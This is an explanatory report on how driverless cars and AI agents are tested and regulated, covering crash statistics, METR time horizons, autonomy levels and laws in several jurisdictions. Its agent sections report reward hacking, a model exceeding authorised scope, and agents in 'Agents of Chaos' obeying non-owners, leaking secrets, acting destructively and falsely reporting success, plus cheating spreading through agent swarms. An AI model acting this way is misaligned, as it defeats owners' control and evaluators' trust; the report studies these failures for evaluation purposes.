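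Some mismatches between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark may bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the company lacks the data to adjust for time of day. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark understates the risk a human driver would face on the same trips.

Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human benchmark far too low. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe", but defend it as a measure of how people actually drive rather than how well they could. It is the right benchmark for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced typical drivers. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive taxi driver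 needs a stricter one. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a standard in its collision-avoidance tests, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so there is no real-world crash rate for them to use as a comparison.

### Other companies

American driverless-car companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so researchers cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that might have merited a police report, and Waymo had 64. These counts do not show that Cruise was safer, because its mileage is unknown and it stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

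Because mileage data is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. If junction collisions make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, the cars may be relatively good at junctions. The method covers every company that files reports, but a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

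Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. For vehicles at Level 3 and above, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 American incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo's driverless mileage roughly tripled over the same period, from about 40 million miles to about 120 million, so the increase in incidents does not show that the cars became more dangerous. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also changed its reporting rules in June 2025.

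The IIHS data end in 2024 and cover only the United States, so they cannot show how Waymo compares with Tesla's later robotaxi service or with Chinese fleets. A fair comparison would need each fleet's driverless mileage, its crashes above the same severity threshold, and a human crash rate for the same streets. Teoh and colleagues want American regulators to require monthly mileage reports by location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

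### Deaths, new places and new software

Waymo's effect on deaths is still uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in its 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be an average of 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and about a one-in-three chance of none.

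Waymo's later figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it has not driven enough to report a statistically significant result for deaths alone. At the human rate of fatal crashes found by IIHS, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to support the conclusion that its own rate is no higher. Waymo has driven farther than that, but a fleet that had been in two fatal crashes, whoever was at fault, would need about 286 million miles.

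The evidence also covers only certain places and conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities in the data have little snow. The main comparison excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them, so it could not have revealed the problem with closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's November recall.

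Software updates raise a further problem. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the zero-failure argument assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo keeps changing its software but combines the results from all versions. It argues that recent versions dominate the total because the fleet now drives much more, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse.

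A faulty update could be hard to spot in crash data. At Waymo's overall rate, a new version would have three or four injury crashes in its first 5 million miles. If the update doubled the risk, it would have about seven, but a version with unchanged risk would also have seven or more about one time in twenty. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to help, because Waymo has averaged only one every 90 million miles. Simulation and track tests have to catch most bad updates before release, since a modest decline in safety may take months to show up in crash data.

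## How general-purpose agents are tested

A benchmark score does not separate whether an agent can finish a task from how much help it needed and whether it stayed within its authority. Suppose that three coding agents each repair 80 of the 100 faults in a test. They all get the same score, even if one works alone, another stops 40 times for a programmer's advice, and the third works alone but copies some answers from a folder that its instructions put off limits.

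Most published evidence on general-purpose agents is about whether they finish tasks. Lassiter and Bent found tests of agents scattered across the research literature, with no standard collection. One of the broader efforts they describe, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, runs agents on nine benchmarks under the same conditions. It also analyses their logs automatically, partly because agents often exploit shortcuts that ordinary scoring misses. Its benchmarks still measure particular skills, such as competitive programming.

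Testers of driverless cars can count crashes per mile because one mile of driving is roughly like another. Agents' tasks have no such common unit, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a person.

### Measuring tasks by human time

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, measured by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% version. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

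METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests agents. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. The agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

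The horizon describes how difficult the work is. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily run for 12 hours, and its horizon should not be compared with the length of a turn in Claude Code. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault.

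The human times also come from people who had never seen the task. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### Reading the curve

METR (2026) models success as a logistic function of the logarithm of human task time. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the formula simplifies to:

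probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, the ratio is 1 and the probability of success is one half. The higher *β* is, the faster that probability falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR estimated that the best public models succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 12 hours and 4 to 1 at one eighth of that length, so 8ᵝ = 4 and *β* is two thirds. Every eightfold increase in task length therefore divides the odds by four.

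| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39% |

An employer might want much more than 50% reliability. The same formula puts the 99% horizon at about 44 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result. The curve also fits short tasks badly, because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial.

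GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group. A user who knew which group a task was in could delegate far more safely than the average suggests.

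### Current estimates and their problems

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

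When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the old set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that there were few very long tasks and that the human completion times for many of them were guesses.

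METR's analysis in March estimated how much several problems could matter for the strongest models of the time.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100% |
| Use of publicly available tasks | Leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7 |
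| Errors in human times | Correcting them might lower the 50% horizon by about 30%, but the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The shape of the fitted curve can cause a model's 50% horizon to fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

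Most of the drop without public tasks came from a few tasks about making programs run better, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. METR suspects that this explains the drop, rather than the model having trained on the answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. A few tasks can therefore change a horizon by hours.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth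 in horizons may have come from crossing this flat stretch, which current models are well past.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that is still untested.

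Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the intended work, which is called *reward hacking*. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate for this reason. METR looks for reward hacking with keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Without such checks, a benchmark would overstate an agent's ability.

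Nearly all the older tasks had answers that a computer could check. The November update added work that needs judgement, and the models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, another research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The week-long horizon therefore does not mean that models can do a typical week of office work.

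### Unaided work at OpenAI

Companies can also measure how well agents do the work their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. These are averages, and results vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring model training but a 75% failure rate for complex code that runs finished models.

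This measure combines ability with independence, so a job that an agent would have finished after one hint does not count as unaided. The 46% is therefore a good guide to how often a researcher can assign a task and give no further help, but a poor one to how much useful work the agents do.

Researchers also choose which tasks to assign, and their choices change over time. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they gave the agents harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, though its tasks are less like real work.

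The two kinds of evidence give different impressions. The curve for the best public models in May predicts about 72% success on a three-hour task, compared with OpenAI's 46%, even though OpenAI's agents were presumably using newer models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

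Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. The multiples are less certain than they look, because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on a different index, and some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone. But METR's own work supports the direction of the gap. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from success rates on similar work in the same company than from a time horizon.

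### How much help an agent needs

Agents often succeed with help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI adds that the report's success charts excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

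Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy, called an *assisted evaluation*, that directly measures how much help an agent needs. The agent gets more help in each round until it reaches a pass mark. The helper, who may be a person or another AI system, keeps a log, which the evaluators use to assign one of the five levels.

| Round | Help available | Level if the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 5: observer |
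| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 4: approver |
| 3 | Advice and preferences as well | 3: consultant |
| 4 | A share of the work as well | 2: collaborator |
| 5 | Direction of the whole task | 1: operator |

An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, which takes a lot of time if the helper is a person. Evaluators can save time by starting at the level they expect. If they expect Level 3 and are right, the agent passes with advice and then fails with approvals alone, so they need two rounds instead of three.

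The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 62% of the tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 91% with advice. It is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 60%, Level 4 if it is 75% and Level 3 if it is 90%. The result also depends on the helper, because an expert's remark about a time zone might help the agent complete a task when a beginner could not. A level from this test means little unless the evaluators also publish the pass mark and describe the helper.

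The test also misses confident mistakes, because an agent does not ask for help with them. The log may then show little user involvement and a low score, but not the reason for either. An agent that needs help can also still be unsafe. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a single approval first. A safety test of unaided ability would flag only the first, but if users readily click "approve", the risks are similar.

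Feng and colleagues outlined the procedure but published no results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* assigned their autonomy levels to 30 products, but based them on documents and demonstrations. OpenAI's intervention figures are closer to what the procedure would measure, but they come from ordinary work, in which nobody repeated the same task with different amounts of help.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper method in which a reviewer reads the code that connects the model to its tools instead of running the agent. The reviewer scores the code for the agent's potential impact and level of oversight. The code might show, for instance, that the agent can send email and that a person must confirm each message. Cihon and colleagues demonstrated the method on selected applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents.

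Reading code is also safer than a live test, because the agent does not run and so cannot delete anything. Code inspection works best for fixed rules. A reviewer who sees that the code always stops for confirmation before a payment can be fairly sure that the agent will stop. But when the code only lets the model ask the user questions, the reviewer cannot tell how often it will ask. Two agents with identical code could behave very differently because they use different models. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it leaves out how the user and the agent interact.

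The two methods could reasonably be combined. A reviewer would first read the code to find out what the agent cannot do without a person, and evaluators would then test the decisions the code leaves to the model.

### Staying within authority

An agent can finish a task without help and still do something it had no permission to do. Testing for this requires a task with a limit that the agent could break, and preferably a reason to break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes such a test, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and evaluators record whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the public product's safeguards.

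An ordinary benchmark could have rewarded the earlier model's behaviour, because persisting despite obstacles helps an agent finish tasks. The improvement is large, but a rate of 0% is more reassuring when it comes from more trials. By the calculation RAND applied to driverless cars, testers would need about 300 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that users create.

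Most such tests involve one person and one agent, but an agent with an email account receives messages from many people, only some of whom have authority over it. *Agents of Chaos* examined this situation. Shapira and colleagues gave each agent an owner, its own virtual machine and access to a shared chat server, then encouraged the participating researchers to try to make the agents fail. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an openly available model.

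The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and used computing resources without limit. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a job when the state of the system contradicted the report. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret. This was out of proportion to the problem and may not have solved it, and the agent did not properly check that the secret was gone.

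Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed. For example, agents refused to help forge an email and resisted some efforts to manipulate them. The researchers designed the study to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Because the participants were experts trying to cause trouble, the results cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary owner would encounter one.

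Because agents can falsely report success, evaluators who rely on an agent's own account of its work will overstate its ability and may miss a violation. In every kind of test, evaluators have to inspect the files, messages and records the agent leaves behind.

*Agents of Chaos* also found unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. Vaid (November 2026) studied this effect on a much larger scale in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, with 17 experiments involving six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the agents went on cheating in new tasks.

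In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid registered the experiment plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The experiments tested cheating on assigned tasks, so they do not show that agents would copy a theft or a leak as readily.

These results show that an agent's clean record when working alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. A company that runs many coding agents would have to test them together, with at least one agent that cheats. It might also want to hide a rejected cheat from the other agents, since rejection alone had little effect.

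### Why long tasks are unforgiving

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of completing 69 steps is already just below 50%. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, the agent would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each one.

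But agents can often correct their mistakes. A coding agent that runs its tests may see that a change has broken the program and undo the change. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *r* is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With *e* at 1% and *n* at 100, that chance is about 37% if the agent repairs no errors and about 90% if it repairs nine in ten.

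| Share of errors repaired | Steps with no lasting error | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Learning to repair 90% of its errors therefore helps an agent as much as making 90% fewer errors. The table slightly overstates the benefit of repair, because repairs take extra steps and an agent can introduce a new error while correcting an old one.

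The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may carry out the next 99 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. METR's figures are another reason to doubt it. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours and a 25% chance of success at 24 hours. METR's fitted curve has an 80% horizon of only 1.5 hours, but a 39% chance of success at 24 hours.

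Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would predict. Two things could contribute to this: agents recover from some errors, and, as GPT-5's results suggest, some short tasks are hard for AI and some long ones are easy. Errors in the human completion times would also make the curve look flatter than it is. The 37% figure is better read as a warning about unchecked work than as a forecast for any real agent.

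An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error and can reverse it. It can easily notice a failed test, but it gets no such signal when it misjudges a client's mood. This may be one reason agents do better on benchmarks with automatic checks than on messier work.

Violations of authority also accumulate, and correcting them afterward helps less. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding its permission at each step has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. If an agent discloses a private document and deletes the message after somebody has read it, the agent may still finish the task, but the deletion does not undo the disclosure. A system can therefore get better at long tasks by recovering from mistakes without becoming much safer to leave unsupervised.

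### When a result lapses

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any of these can change how the agent behaves, even if the product name stays the same.

New models make the clearest difference. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the success rate on one public task in METR's collection, training a small chatbot, rose from 0% to 100%. Results on OpenAI's test of authorised scope changed just as sharply between two models. Both changes were improvements, but a user could not have known that without repeating the tests, and a model that improves on one measure can get worse on another.

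Giving an agent a new tool can create new situations in which it should ask for approval, even if the model stays the same. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool that can alter a database. An agent that reliably asks before sending email might not ask before deleting a customer's record. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also change how it and its user divide the work. Feng and colleagues would therefore require developers to renew an agent's autonomy certificate after such changes, with a quicker review for minor ones.

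Relaxing an agent's permissions removes a safeguard that may have affected its earlier test results. If a person approved every step during the test, the score measures the agent and the person together, much as test miles with a safety driver measure both the car and the driver. A company would have to retest the agent with auto-approve on before relying on it unsupervised.

Some agents change without their developer deciding to change them. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept long-term memories and could edit the files that held their operating instructions. An agent that passed a test on Monday might be following different instructions by Friday. Its owner could lock those files, or at least check them for changes, but locking the memory as well would make a personal agent much less useful.

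Repeating every test after every change is impractical. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon, and the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. In May 2026 its public list still had no figures for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A company can instead run a short set of tests after every change and add tests for whatever changed. An agent that has just gained access to a bank account most needs tests about payments, including some where the easiest way to finish the job is to spend more than its owner allowed.

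## What the law requires of vehicles and of agents

Vehicle regulators first ask whether a person or a machine is driving. If a machine is driving, they require evidence about it and hold a named company responsible for that evidence. AI laws usually base their requirements on what a system is for or how powerful its model is. An agent that asks for approval before every step can therefore be subject to the same requirements as one that works unsupervised overnight.

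### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, meaning systems at SAE Level 3 or above. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers among the vehicles the rules cover.

The rules contain few numbers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes a requirement that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which comes with no fixed test to pass or fail. Instead, each manufacturer has to produce evidence of four kinds:

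- A *safety management system* is the set of procedures by which a company handles risk, from the first design to the last car on the road. It covers matters such as who may take safety decisions and what training they need, and internal and outside auditors check it.
- A safety case argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, much as Waymo's does.
- Tests have to combine simulation, closed tracks and public roads. The authorities may question whether a simulator is realistic enough and ask for more tests.
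- *In-service monitoring and reporting* continues after the sale. The company investigates safety problems, reports them to the authorities and uses what it learns to revise its list of hazards. Each vehicle also has to record data about its automated driving.

The manufacturer must also declare the system's operational design domain, including its roads, weather, lighting and geographic limits. Within that domain, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Gardner, 2026). This benchmark is stricter than one based on the average driver but vaguer, since nobody has crash statistics for careful drivers alone. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers either compare their system with a reference driver or describe how a careful driver behaves, without presuming that either approach is better. Two authorities could therefore accept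 different evidence for the same claim.

The UN rules go further than SAE on one weak point of Level 3 by requiring manufacturers to design for a user who sleeps through a takeover request. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the system must verify that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe, controlled state by itself if nobody responds.

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) treats the rules as a beginning, not as proof that the technology works. That seems right, because much depends on the quality of each company's evidence.

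### Whom the rules bind, and when

The forum adopted two texts with largely the same technical content because its members belong to two treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty. Most of that treaty's members, including the EU countries, Japan and South Korea, approve vehicle types before sale and accept one another's approvals. The *global technical regulation* comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. This second text is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

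Regulation No. 185, one of the new UN rules for driverless vehicles, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members of the 1958 agreement object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July. Even if the regulation takes effect, it will not apply to members that object or choose not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

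The United States backed the UN template but has to do little more than consider it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members should start a national process to adopt some or all of the text, and give written notice if they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must be specific and objective, so a general duty not to cause collisions would not qualify.

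China's mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs describes, came out five weeks after the UN vote. It also requires a Level 3 system to reach a minimal risk condition if its user does not take over. China's delegate had told a UN working party that the national rule would build on the global draft and add more detail. The EU already had approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

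| Rule | Where it has legal force | When |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Members of the 1958 agreement that do not opt out | End of January 2027, unless too many object |
| Global technical regulation | Nowhere until a country adopts it | No fixed date |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | China, for Levels 3 and 4 | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The EU, for fully automated vehicles | Already in force |

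The forum also had to amend older rules that assumed a vehicle has a driver's controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports 92 such amendments. National traffic law still determines where an approved type of vehicle may drive itself. The international carmakers' association has asked for more harmonised rules on use as well, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

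### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates vehicles and also reassigns the legal duties of the people around them. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. A Level 2 car cannot meet this definition, however good its software is. To gain authorisation, a vehicle must also be able to drive safely and legally without that monitoring.

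Each authorised vehicle has an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations. It commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they ask for, and senior managers can be personally liable.

Some features need a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it. While the feature is on, this person does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. When the car issues a request to take over, they have a set period to respond, after which they are legally the driver again. They keep duties unrelated to how the car drives, such as having insurance. The British role closely resembles SAE's fallback-ready user, but it determines whether a court can convict the person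 rather than only describing what they should do.

If a vehicle needs no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The operator may be a different company from the one responsible for the driving, so regulators might have to examine both companies if a remote assistant gave a bad answer.

The Act also lets ministers reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, so a carmaker that advertised a Level 2 system as self-driving could commit an offence. Most of the scheme is not yet running. Gardner noted in July 2026 that the government still had to write the detailed rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. Ministers have aimed for full operation in the second half of 2027.

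### Crash reports and permits in the United States

No American federal rule requires a company to prove its driving system is safe before using it. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, and it learns about many defects through compulsory crash reports. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) sets out the reporting duties, which apply only to the manufacturers and operators the agency has named in an order.

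| Crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Within five days |
| Property damage only, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Smaller damage, if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report | Monthly |

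A crash counts if the system was on when it happened or at any point in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA says it places extra duties on automated driving systems because they perform the whole driving task without a driver's involvement. Here the law does require more of systems with more autonomy, even though automated driving and driver-assistance systems may have the same crash rate.

The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism. It declined to collect reports of near-misses because this would burden companies, and it stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amended order for dropping some reports and for doing little about companies that under-report. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another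 three years. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing federal requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, though the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would replace much of the current state-by-state system with a federal one.

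For now, the states grant permission to operate. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and companies also need the utilities regulator's permission to charge passengers. The state can withdraw or narrow these permissions. It suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Arizona mainly asks companies to certify in writing that they meet its conditions. Texas was just as relaxed for a long time, but a 2025 law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. The current dispute is over lorries. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation.

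### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Software agents have no equivalent of these permits. The closest binding rule on supervising them is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, and reject or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a stop in a safe state.

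Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the risks, the context and the system's "level of autonomy", but does not generally require a person to approve each action. The Act provides no scale of autonomy levels, so the provider has to judge how much oversight is enough. An agent that runs by itself while a trained person watches could comply. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

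The duty to stop safely may be the hardest to meet for agents that do work such as database migrations. A provider would have to build in points where the agent can stop safely, or explain to the customer when not to press the stop button.

None of this applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, delayed this. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law. The European Commission only has to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

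Article 14 applies to a general-purpose agent only if the agent's intended purpose makes it high-risk. An agent sold to sort job applications is high-risk, but one that books trips, edits code and pays bills generally is not, even if it runs unsupervised for weeks and has access to a bank account. Because the provider defines the intended purpose, it can keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms and instructions.

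That does not protect a customer who ignores the terms. An employer that uses a general-purpose agent to rank job candidates may legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The employer would then have to guarantee effective oversight of a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

The Act also places duties on the companies that make general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The criteria for systemic risk include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Because these duties concern the model, they do not change when a user turns on auto-approve.

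### Singapore's framework, and rules that grade autonomy

Singapore has dealt with agents more directly in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before using it and to limit its tools and access accordingly. The risk factors include how sensitive the agent's data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, whether its actions are reversible, and how much autonomy it has.

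The framework also recommends that organisations make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. The framework advises having people approve actions at significant checkpoints, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. Because approvers can become complacent, it also recommends checking whether their oversight still works. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, but ignoring the advice is not in itself illegal.

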